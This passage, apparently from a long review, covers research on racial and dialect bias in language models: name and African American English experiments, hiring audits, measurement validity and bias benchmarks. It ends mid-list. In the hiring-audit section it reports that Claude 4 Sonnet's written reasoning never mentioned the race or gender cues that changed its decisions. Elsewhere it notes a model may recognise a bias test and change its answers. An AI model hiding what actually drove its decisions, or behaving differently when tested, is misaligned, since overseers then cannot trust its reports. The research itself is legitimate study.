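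OLMo 2 never predicted that a writer of African American English (AAE) was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. OLMo 2 may have responded to the wording without associating it with race, but a model's predictions about a writer are only a rough guide to its internal processing.

Black and white names changed the models' answers in almost the same way (a correlation of about .99), so most of the effect came from giving the user any name at all.

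### Nineteen models label short texts

Researchers increasingly use language models to label texts, for instance by marking which posts are angry. Petter Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* tests whether racial cues affect these labels. Its experiment with names collected about 4 million judgements from 19 models made by nine organisations. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick.

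The study used 211 short self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Each appeared once with a white name and once with a Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arab name of the same gender. In each of 39 tasks, the model answered 1 if a description, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", was more likely than not to be true of the person, and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of 1s for the minority names minus the share for the white names, so −0.060 means six fewer 1s per 100 texts for the minority names.

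These were some of the clearest gaps for each group, averaged over the 19 models. The number of models with a gap in the same direction is in brackets:

| Names | Rated higher | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|
| Black | hireable +0.031 (19), gossipy +0.019 (18), nurturing +0.014 (17), aggressive +0.012 (18) | self-disciplined −0.060 (18), warm −0.023 (18), ambitious −0.019 (15) |
| Asian | intelligent +0.043 (17), hireable +0.030 (17), creative +0.026 (15) | sociable −0.040 (18), confident −0.036 (18), leader −0.032 (17), self-disciplined −0.031 (19) |
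| Hispanic | intelligent +0.036 (17), assertive +0.031 (17), poor +0.022 (18) | self-disciplined −0.028 (17), good communicator −0.028 (17), background in science or technology −0.027 (18) |
| Arab | hireable +0.076 (19), intelligent +0.038 (17), ambitious +0.024 (18) | compliant −0.030 (19), self-disciplined −0.026 (18), angry −0.024 (18) |

The Asian profile resembles the "bamboo ceiling", a pattern in which people regard Asian Americans as clever but not as leaders. Other results don't match familiar stereotypes. For example, the models rated people with Arab names as less angry and people with Hispanic names as more intelligent. The stereotype that African Americans are lazy barely appears in the ratings for "lazy" (+0.004, with 14 models in agreement), though the lower ratings for self-discipline are similar to it.

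#### How strong the evidence from names is

Of the 2,964 combinations of model, task and group, only 116 (4%) had a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of tests. Twelve of these concern a single result, the higher hireability of Arab names. The response totals imply roughly 750 pairs for each combination, which is few enough that chance can easily hide a gap of two or three points.

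The agreement between models is more impressive. If names made no difference and each model's errors were independent, 18 or more of the 19 would lean the same way about once in 13,000 tries. But the models learned from similar text and judged the same names, so their errors aren't independent, and any odd feature of the name lists could push all 19 in the same direction.

The name lists have some odd features. Törnberg chose the names that a language model placed closest to phrases such as "Black American community" and furthest from the other groups. The names for Black women include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest someone elderly. The names for Black men include Jaylen and Trevon, which sound much younger than Willard and Ralph on the white list. The Arab names include Arlene and Rajesh, which are not typically Arab. Age could explain part of a gap in self-discipline, and a weak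 racial signal could hide a real effect.

All four groups are also compared with the same 40 white names. If those names suggested unusually disciplined people, every other group would look less disciplined in comparison. This may be why all 19 models gave lower ratings even to Asian names, which people often associate with discipline. The lower self-discipline ratings for minority names are therefore consistent across the four groups, but they aren't four separate pieces of evidence.

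### Why dialect has a much larger effect

In the second experiment, Törnberg rewrote 15 of the self-introductions in AAE by applying nine features of its grammar, such as "ain't" for "isn't". Another 20 pairs were angry or frustrated messages, which the models rated for anger and toxicity. Five of the tasks allow a direct comparison with the Black names:

| Judgement | Black name instead of white name | AAE instead of SAE |
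|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Hireable | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | −0.148 |
| Poor | +0.005 | +0.078 |

Dialect has the largest effect on the two judgements about language itself, which are whether the tone is professional and whether the writer is an "educated speaker". Many people take a professional tone to mean one that follows SAE conventions, and a model can learn this convention without judging the writer negatively in other ways. The models rated AAE writers as far less likely to be an "educated speaker", but only slightly less likely to have attended university (−0.061). This suggests that much of the gap for "educated speaker", the largest of all, comes from how the models interpret that label.

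Register can't explain all of the differences, however, because the wording of an introduction, formal or informal, is not evidence that its writer has been in prison or used drugs. Llama 4 Maverick judged that the writer had probably been in prison for 22% of the AAE texts and none of the SAE texts. For drug use, the figures were 26.9% for AAE and 0.4% for SAE.

The table doesn't show that models react more strongly to race when dialect signals it, because a dialect changes the whole text while a name changes only one word. The experiment also had no informal SAE texts or other dialects for comparison. Hofmann and colleagues included such controls and found that AAE had an effect beyond that of non-standard writing in general, but mostly in much older models.

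The study is also limited by having only 15 pairs of introductions. Thousands of repeated answers make the average for each introduction more precise, but they don't add new introductions. All 19 models produced statistically significant gaps for professional tone and educated speaker, so those results are unlikely to depend on one or two introductions. The smaller gaps might change with a different set. The models also judged ten introductions at a time, usually a mix of both dialects, which may have made the contrast more noticeable.

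### Judging two dialects side by side

Kondapally and colleagues tested the effect of such a contrast directly by having three models rate matched tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. In one condition, each prompt contained a single tweet, and in the other it contained both the AAE tweet and its SAE translation. Each model rated everything five times, and the researchers used the most common score.

They measured the gap with Cohen's d, which divides the average score difference between paired tweets by the standard deviation of those differences. If SAE tweets score 0.5 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.5, conventionally a medium effect.

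When the models rated tweets alone, SAE had the advantage on nearly every trait, but many of the effects were small. The largest were for articulation, with a d of about 0.59 to 0.69 in all three models. Most gaps grew when the models saw both tweets. For DeepSeek-V3, the average d rose by 52%. These are some of the average ratings from the side-by-side condition, with SAE first and AAE second:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Small version of GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
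|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84, 3.03 | 3.51, 2.87 | 3.31, 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01, 2.61 | 3.13, 2.82 | 2.89, 2.30 |
| Stupidity | 1.17, 1.86 | 1.69, 2.08 | 1.96, 2.81 |
| Laziness | 1.43, 1.72 | 1.76, 2.14 | 2.12, 3.02 |
| Determination | 3.01, 2.79 | 3.48, 3.20 | 3.03, 3.00 |

A likely reason is that the two tweets have the same meaning, so a model scoring them together has little except the dialect to tell them apart. This matters in practice because employers often compare applicants with one another. But real applicants also differ in other ways, which might reduce dialect's effect on the ranking.

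Besides showing two tweets instead of one, the side-by-side prompt asked for scores under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2", whereas the other prompt asked only about the content of a tweet. Judging a person may bring out stereotypes that judging a sentence doesn't. When Kondapally and colleagues tried other versions of Llama, showing both tweets together did not consistently widen the gaps.

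The effect of naming the dialects also depended on the format. In the side-by-side condition, the labels "SAE" and "AAVE" widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the small version of GPT-4. But when the models rated tweets alone, the labels reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

### Training a model to give equal scores

A developer could train a model to give the same scores to two tweets that mean the same thing. Kondapally and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair, they trained the model to give both tweets the scores it had given the Standard American English (SAE) tweet on its own. They chose the SAE scores because these were less negative, not because they regarded SAE as the correct form of English.

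The training reduced the average gap for about half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets alone. In the detailed results, the gaps for laziness, unsophistication and incoherence shrank, while those for intelligence, articulation and aggression grew. But the paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, so it is unclear which ones did.

In the side-by-side condition, the gaps shrank for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression but grew for the other eight traits. The model had learned from scores for tweets it rated one at a time, and this learning did not carry over reliably to comparisons. Simply telling the model not to let dialect influence the scores also had mixed effects.

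Refusals make the results harder to interpret. In the single-tweet condition, Llama refused to rate 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the SAE tweets before the training, and about 5% and 3% afterwards. The scores before and after training therefore cover different sets of tweets, and some of the change in the gaps may come from tweets that the model had initially refused to rate.

### Résumé audits and the reversal in hiring

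Studies of human employers mostly agree on the direction of discrimination. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 experiments in 30 countries. It found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring, which had changed little over time. In the largest American experiment they describe, with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

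Recent language models mostly don't repeat this pattern when the cue is a name. Gao and colleagues based their audit on that large American experiment and used about 6,000 real job postings. Only GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results are no longer statistically significant after correction for testing 14 models. Among OpenAI's models, the gap was 2.12 points in favour of white names in GPT-3.5, 0.61 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o mini, and almost zero in GPT-5.4 mini.

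Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in the same direction. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the models they tested treated Black and white applicants almost equally. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 points, always in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing language about diversity from the company description made little difference. However, every prompt warned against discrimination, which may have pushed the models towards Black applicants.

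Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed their effect on the decisions.

Audits that measure something other than a yes-or-no decision give less consistent results. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. On average, the estimates were highest for Asian versions and lowest for white and Native American versions, but the order varied by model. With one set of instructions, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were statistically significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. Four models were also asked to identify the group of each version. They recognised only 8% of the white versions,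 mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. The low estimates for white applicants may therefore reflect the lack of a clear minority cue.

Some audits found bias against minority applicants. Keita and colleagues describe one in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave Black men lower scores. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews others, including one in which models preferred white applicants to Hispanic ones in hiring emails, though the result varied with the prompt. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found no clear difference for Black names in hiring, and concludes that whether a model rates, ranks or decides on applicants can matter about as much as the applicant's group.

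#### Is it overcorrection?

The hireability ratings in the names experiment fit the pattern in the yes-or-no audits. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, although the gap wasn't statistically significant for any single model. Törnberg suggests that post-training has overcorrected a well-known bias. Anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" and notice a lower score, so developers have a strong reason to fix that bias. Dialect bias is harder to check for, and few people would think to test whether a name affects ratings of self-discipline.

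This explanation is plausible and consistent with the change after GPT-3.5. But the evidence for that change depends on a single model from 2023, and neither Törnberg nor Gao and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. The explanation also doesn't account for the differences between groups. If developers corrected the most publicised bias, Black names should have gained the most, but Arab names gained more than twice as much and Hispanic names gained nothing (−0.001).

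If post-training has gone too far, further instructions may not be the best remedy. Karvonen and Marks instead edited the internal activity of four open models as they read each résumé. Their formula resembles the one for removing a gender direction from word vectors:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the model's internal vector, u is a direction of length 1 that separates Black from white names, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts with Black names average 3 along this direction and texts with white names average 1, the edit sets every text's value along it to 2.

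The racial gap in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test. The edit also worked when the only cue was membership in a historically Black college's alumni group, although the researchers had found the direction using other material. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the other two. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so an employer who uses a commercial model through its public interface can't apply it.

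None of these résumé audits varied the applicant's dialect. In the text-labelling study, AAE lowered hireability about ten times as much as a Black name raised it. A model that passes a name test, or even favours Black names, could still reject a Black applicant for writing in AAE.

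## When a model's score can be compared with a human score

Testing whether a model mirrors human stereotypes means comparing a measure of the model with a measure of people, and that comparison can be invalid even if each measure works well alone. A hiring audit doesn't need a human measure, because it compares the model's responses to the same résumé under two names.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply social scientists' theory of measurement to computer systems. They distinguish a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from the observable signs researchers use to infer it. One of their examples is programs that choose patients for extra medical care. Developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but had the programs predict the cost of each patient's care. Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same needs, and only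 18% of the patients one program selected were Black.

How strongly people associate African Americans with laziness is also a construct. Researchers infer it from the share of students who pick "lazy" from a list, the speed of a key press or the probability of a word, and each inference requires assumptions.

A reliable measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to measure, which Jacobs and Wallach stress is always a matter of degree. A valid measure of stereotypes should cover the whole construct (content validity), agree with sound measures of the same thing (convergent validity), avoid tracking something else, such as reading ability (discriminant validity), and help predict related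 outcomes, such as decisions (predictive validity).

### Matching the two measures

A model's score is easiest to compare with a human score if both concern the same trait, signal the group in the same way, answer the same question and use comparable scales. Readers also need to know who the people were, and the model's result should survive small changes to the prompt. The table applies all of these conditions except stability to the main comparisons:

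| Comparison | Same words or traits? | Same group cue? | Same question? | Comparable scale? | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors and the Implicit Association Test (Caliskan and colleagues) | Yes | Mostly the same names | No: contexts of words, speed of sorting | No | 26 people |
| Word vectors and ratings (Kozlowski and colleagues) | Yes | Similar | Roughly | For correlation only | 398 Americans, weighted |
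| Dialect prompts and the Princeton surveys (Hofmann and colleagues) | Yes, for 37 of 84 adjectives | No: a dialect, a named group | No: a contrast, a choice from a list | For rankings only | Students at one university |
| Word pairing and the Implicit Association Test (Bai and colleagues) | Yes | Partly: words replace faces | No: choice of label, speed of sorting | No | Earlier test-takers |
| Trait lists (Nicolas and Caliskan) | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Yes | Participants in a similar study |
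| Free association (Abramski and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 people per word |

The free-association study meets the most conditions. Its results differ by category, so they don't support a general claim that models are more or less biased than people. People showed stronger gender stereotypes than any of the three models. The models were more biased than people on religion, and all three showed some bias on sexual orientation, where people showed almost none. The models' associations with "muslim" were also more favourable than people's, so a model that is more biased than people may not have the same biases.

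### What a correlation hides

Suppose people rate the competence of four groups on a scale from 1 to 5, and two models do the same:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Correlation with people | Slope | Average difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | | | |
| Model A | 3.40 | 3.45 | 3.50 | 3.55 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |

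Both models correlate perfectly with people. Yet Model A shrinks the gaps between groups tenfold, while Model B doubles them. The formula explains why the correlation doesn't register this:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a human rating, y is a model's rating, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Adding a constant to every y doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only distances from the average. Doubling every y's distance from ȳ doesn't change it either, because the numerator and denominator both double.

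The slope, Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)², does depend on the size of the gaps, because it measures how much the model's rating changes when the human rating rises by one point. The average difference is a poor substitute. Model A does better on it than Model B despite barely distinguishing the groups, and so would a model that gave every group 3.25, with a score of 0.50. A useful report would therefore give the correlation, the slope and the average ratings together.

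A match between model and human scores is also weaker evidence when there are few groups. A model that ordered four groups at random would match the human order one time in 24. With only two groups, such as Black and white Americans, a correlation across groups is always 1 or −1 unless the model or the people surveyed rate both groups equally. Researchers who compare two groups therefore have to correlate across traits, and the result depends on which traits they include. The choice of identities had a similar effect in Joseph and Morgan's study, where word vectors matched surveys better for gender than for race, partly because the identities on their list varied more by gender.

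*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) gives a real example of compressed ratings, though it did not test race. Ostrow and Lopez asked 97 people and three models how society views seven groups, including women, gay men and nonbinary people. The models' order of the groups correlated strongly with people's for competence and moderately for warmth. But people's average ratings ranged from about 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, while the models' ranged only from 3 to 4, so the models made the groups look better and more alike than people did.

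Ostrow and Lopez also asked people and models for the single word that best described each group. People could choose unfavourable words such as "cold", but the models' list contained only favourable ones, because models generally refused to use the others. In such a task, a model's answers will look more favourable than people's, whatever its associations are.

### How unreliable human data limit agreement

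Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the model's measure × reliability of the human measure)

People who take the Implicit Association Test (IAT) twice get scores that correlate at about .50. So even a perfectly reliable measure of exactly the same thing could correlate with individuals' IAT scores at no more than √.50, or about .71.

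Most comparisons with models use ratings averaged over many people, which are more reliable than one person's ratings. If one person's rating has reliability R, the average of k people's ratings has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). When R is .2, the average of eight people's ratings has a reliability of .67, and the highest correlation a model could be expected to have with it is .82. With 100 people, these figures rise to .96 and .98. The harm ratings in StereoTales came from about eight people per association, so a model that disagreed with them somewhat might not be wrong.

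The Princeton surveys have this problem as well. In the 2012 survey, 11% of 135 students chose "lazy" for African Americans and 9% chose "ignorant". Each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the order of the two words could easily be chance. In 1933, by contrast, 75% chose "lazy". A model's agreement with the 2012 survey may be lower partly because the human ranking is noisier. But noise can't explain all of the drop, because RoBERTa's overt associations agreed with that survey fairly well.

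A larger sample doesn't help if the human measure captures the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can create a false sense of security. For example, two programs that predict crime from arrest records will tend to agree, even though arrests are a poor guide to who commits crimes. Two tests that use the words "black" and "white" may also agree because both reflect the meanings of the colours.

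Whether a model's score can be compared with a human IAT score also depends on what the IAT measures, which is disputed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* favours the view that IAT scores reflect learned regularities, and a language model could have a close counterpart to those. It is much less clear what the model's counterpart would be if the scores reflect personal attitudes.

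### A list, a contrast and a dialect

The Princeton students chose words that seemed typical of African Americans. Hofmann and colleagues ranked words by how much more probable they were after African American English (AAE) than after Standard American English (SAE). A word that is common after both dialects therefore ranks low.

Ranking words by contrast would change the human results too. If the percentages of students who chose each word in the 2012 survey were compared with those for "Americans", African Americans would have contrast scores of log(11/14), or −0.24, for "lazy" and log(9/24), or −0.98, for "ignorant". Both words would count as traits of Americans in general. These figures can't settle how the students saw the two races, because "Americans" is not the same category as white people. But they do show that choices from a list are not interchangeable with contrast scores. To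 match the human survey more closely, a researcher could give a model the 84 adjectives, ask it many times to pick the five most typical of a named group, and count its choices.

The dialect comparison also changes both who is answering and how they learn the group's race. A full comparison needs people's and models' stereotypes of a named group, and people's and models' descriptions of the writers of the same tweets. Hofmann and colleagues have all except people's descriptions of the writers. If people reading the tweets today also called the writers lazy, dirty and ignorant, the models' covert stereotypes would be neither archaic nor more negative than people's. This is quite possible, given how harshly listeners judged the speaker whose alibi was in AAE.

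### Models that may have seen the survey

Textbooks and articles have described the Princeton results for decades, and many of these descriptions are probably in models' training data. A model could therefore reproduce a survey's results because it has stored the published answers, which researchers call contamination. Contamination raises the model's agreement with people without showing that the model would apply the stereotype to anyone.

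The risk is greatest when a prompt names a group and asks for the cultural stereotype, because a model could answer well by describing a survey. The risk is lower for dialect prompts, which mention neither race nor surveys. That advantage partly makes up for the mismatch between the cues. Word-pairing tests carry a different risk, because a model may recognise the IAT and change its answers, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning suggests.

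Researchers could test for contamination by giving a model a few rows of the 1933 results and asking for the rest. A model that supplied 84% for "superstitious" would almost certainly have learned the table. Researchers could also add traits that no published survey has used, or compare the model with a survey conducted after its training ended. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reduced the risk in its study of opinion surveys by using only American data from 2016 onwards, but models released in 2025 or 2026 could still have been trained on those data.

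### People's own answers and their predictions of others

To avoid familiar survey questions, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used four inkblots and eight abstract artworks with no agreed meaning. One sample of 300 Americans gave their own responses to four of the pictures, naming three objects, three concepts and a feeling for each. Other samples predicted how members of two groups would respond. The pairs of groups were Republicans and Democrats, men and women, extroverts and introverts, city and country people, and morning and night people, with no pair defined by race.

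GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did the same tasks. For the "own response" task, the prompt told the model that it belonged to one of the groups. Zhao and colleagues then had the same two models guess from the words alone which group each response represented. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. These are some of the results when GPT-4o mini did the guessing:

| Responses from | Task | Political party | Gender | City or country |
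|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Own response | 49.3% | 53.8% | 50.8% |
| People | Prediction for a group | 65.0% | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Own response, as a group member | 50.5% | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Prediction for a group | 90.4% | 84.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Own response, as a group member | 64.0% | 59.9% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Prediction for a group | 79.3% | 90.4% | 95.0% |

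People's own responses were almost no help in identifying their group, yet people expected the groups to differ. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype exaggeration" because they think people moderately exaggerate weak but real tendencies. The models predicted much sharper differences, using words very different from those that people or the models had given as their own responses. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination".

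Models differ from people more clearly in degree than in kind. Republicans' and Democrats' own responses were indistinguishable in this test, so people who predicted a political difference had no visible tendency to exaggerate. People's predictions used words similar to those in their own responses, while the models' often didn't, which is better evidence that the two use different processes.

The comparison also has two weaknesses. First, the models being tested did the guessing, and they may recognise each other's stereotypes more easily than people's. Second, 300 different people made the human predictions for each pair of groups, whereas each model answered the same prompt 80 times. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this lack of individual variety by showing GPT-4o mini a person's responses to three pictures and asking it to predict that person's response to a fourth. Its answers were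 still more alike than people's. But this test was about people's own responses, so it doesn't show whether the same information would make the model's predictions about groups less stereotyped.

Researchers must compare a model's answers about racial stereotypes with human answers to the same question. Surveys of what Black Americans believe about themselves, what white Americans believe about Black Americans, and what people think society believes could give three different benchmarks. A model asked to predict a group's views should not be compared with people who gave their own.

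### Simulated survey respondents

Some companies and researchers now ask a model to answer surveys as if it were a particular person, which is quicker and cheaper than recruiting people. Chen and colleagues tested how well this works with two Claude and two Llama models, using 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. For the US questions, each prompt described a real respondent's age, sex, race, education, region and politics, and the model predicted that person's answer.

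The models reproduced the overall spread of American answers almost exactly when they gave a probability for each option. They were much worse at predicting individual people's answers. For the American questions, a simple table of the most common answer among similar people was right 58.9% of the time, and no model was more accurate. For the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

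They also made groups look too different. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Across the American questions, the gap between the most and least extreme groups in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers was typically 2.3 times the real gap. Larger models did not reliably exaggerate less than smaller ones in the same family.

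Part of this exaggeration could come from asking the models for a single answer. Suppose 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives agree with a statement. If the groups are the same size, politics explains only 1% of the variation. A model that always gave the most likely answer for each group would predict that every liberal agrees and every conservative disagrees, so politics would explain 100%. The models also exaggerated when they gave probabilities, so asking for a single answer can't be the whole explanation unless the calculation used only the most probable option.

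Chen and colleagues included race in the American prompts and analysed it as one of their groupings, but they give no separate result for it. Their clearest examples concern politics and country. They also measured the opinions that groups hold, not the traits that others attach to them, so the study can't show that models exaggerate the stereotype that Black people are lazy.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models, the newest of them GPT-4, with 3,200 Americans. The study covered 16 identities, including Black, white and Asian people, as well as Black and white men and women. For each identity, they collected 100 answers from members of the group and 100 from each model. They also asked outsiders to answer as they thought a member would.

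Wang and colleagues expected models to resemble people outside a group more than its members, because text that names a group is often written by outsiders. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the clearest racial result was for white people. The models resembled outsiders more than members in 23 of 24 combinations of model and measure. The results for Black and Asian people did not consistently show this pattern. The result for white people was much weaker (15 of 48 combinations) on two questions, one of them about immigration, where identity is relevant to the answer but is not what the question is about. The effect disappeared in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

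White people may rarely mention their own race, so explicit references to whiteness may often come from others. Using names such as Darnell Pierre instead of labels such as "Black man" often brought models' answers for Black men and women closer to the answers that members of those groups gave, though not all the way.

Wang and colleagues also report that models flatten groups by giving too little variety within them. Training rewards a model for the most likely text, so uncommon views within a group tend to disappear. Chen and colleagues found larger gaps between groups and describe this as the opposite of flattening, but the two can occur together. If the variation between groups is 1 and the variation within them is 9, group membership explains 10% of the total. Reducing the variation within groups to 1 raises the figure to 50% without moving the groups further apart. The larger gaps therefore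 suggest that models push groups apart as well as reducing the variety within them.

### Flawed benchmarks and unstable scores

Developers usually check models with ready-made bias tests, or benchmarks, rather than new surveys of people. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs contain sets of similar sentences and measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped version. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined these two benchmarks and two others, and found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear account of what they measured. Some pairs differed in more than the group mentioned, compared groups that weren't real alternatives, or contained no recognisable stereotype. A model's preference between such sentences may be unrelated to prejudice.

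Later researchers have tried to address these problems by keeping the stereotypes fixed and varying the test conditions. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) changes the surrounding context and measures how much the model's choices change. It does not claim to measure a model's "true bias" or to predict harm. *BiAxisBias* (2026) varies how the question is put. Both treat a single score as a result for one set of conditions.

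In the study of simulated respondents, reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the two Claude models' answers to the American questions, while repeating an identical prompt changed only 1 to 3%. If a model's agreement with a human survey also depends on the order of the options, a score from one order isn't enough to measure that agreement.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks with similar aims agree by ranking 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks. Rankings from safety benchmarks with the same stated aim often correlated only weakly. Two benchmarks can reasonably define bias in different ways, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that either is invalid. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks with the same aim, so a question's format can influence a ranking more than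 its subject does.

Rankings of models by accuracy on BBQ, the question-answering test, correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. This is probably because a model must work out whether a passage contains enough information to answer, and stronger models do this better. BBQ scores could therefore rise because models read more carefully, even if their associations with racial groups have not changed. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

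*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about language model benchmarks, suggests that tests throughout the field are often only weakly linked to what they are meant to measure, which can lead to unsupported scientific claims.

### Do association scores predict decisions?

In an early test of predictive validity, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias inside hundreds of trained models with bias in the models' behaviour and found no reliable correlation that held across settings. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) points out that such early studies mostly used word vectors and tasks unlike modern decision-making. Some more recent studies have found weak links, and others have found stronger ones in tasks such as summarising text.

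Abramski and colleagues argue that the sceptical studies covered only models' internal representations, and that associations in written answers may predict behaviour better. Bai and colleagues found a link between GPT-4's word pairings and its decisions, which supports this, but the pairings were still in the prompt when GPT-4 made those decisions.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured models' associations and decisions separately. The study used Chilean surnames that signal social class, so it did not test race. In the association task, eight recent models divided 100 points among levels of status for people with each surname. In the decision task, the models scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared with different surnames but identical evidence.

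All but one of the models gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. The gap ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But elite surnames hardly affected the models' decisions. In five models, including Gemini, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a nominally significant advantage for elite surnames. That advantage was small, and the model's association between elite surnames and high status was among the weakest.

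Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was .20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.59 to .79, so a strong link in either direction remains possible. The decision effects were also so small that there was little for the associations to predict. Applicants came with clear evidence of merit, and a surname might matter more when a model has less information about the applicant. The study does show that a very strong association in a model need not affect a particular decision.

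In audits of names and dialect, recent models often favour Black names in hiring but rate AAE writers as less hireable, so there is also no reason to assume a simple link between a model's racial associations and its decisions. A good test would measure both with the same racial cue, in separate conversations and in many models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .3, researchers would need about 85 models.

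## Whether it is unfair for a model to mirror a stereotype

Suppose a well-designed study found that a language model associates laziness with African Americans exactly as strongly as the American public does. This finding would not show whether the model treats anyone unfairly. The model's developer might argue that any fault lies with society, because the model only learned from text that society wrote, but this argument would probably not convince a job applicant whom the model had marked down.

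### Representational and allocational harm

Researchers usually divide the harms of biased systems into two kinds. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines representational harm as portraying someone in a negative, stereotypical or otherwise unfair way because of their identity. Allocational harm is an inequitable distribution of resources, opportunities or services. A chatbot causes representational harm if it writes that Black people are lazy, and a screening program causes allocational harm if it rejects an applicant for writing in African American English (AAE).

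*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) cites a study in which online searches for people's names showed advertisements containing the word "arrest" more often when the first name was associated with Black people than when it was associated with white people. Such an advertisement demeans the person, and it could also keep them from getting a job if an employer runs the search.

The definitions can't show whether mirroring a stereotype is unfair, because they already contain the words "unfair" and "inequitable". Someone who thinks the output is fair will deny that it does either kind of harm.

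Researchers also disagree about where representational harm occurs. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate the words of an utterance from its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question, but its purpose is to make a request, and its effect may be that someone passes the salt. They define stereotyping by its purpose. A stereotyping output presents a group's members as like one another and unlike other people, and treats some trait, even a flattering one, as a mark of truly belonging to the group. They think such an output does harm as soon as a system produces it, by entrenching an unjust social hierarchy. Jennifer Chien and David Danks, whose work they discuss, instead locate the harm in people's minds, for example in stress or in how people understand their own identity.

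Corvi and colleagues define representational harm so that a researcher can find it by reading a model's output, while Chien and Danks's account requires studying the people the output affects. Reading output is much easier, but under the first definition a stereotyped story that nobody ever read would, oddly, still count as entrenching a hierarchy. That definition also applies to single outputs, as Corvi and colleagues acknowledge, whereas many findings about models concern how often something appears across many outputs. If a model makes Black characters athletes unusually often, there may be nothing wrong with any one of the stories.

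### The defence from accuracy

The developer's reply depends on four claims:

1. The model's associations match real differences between racial groups.
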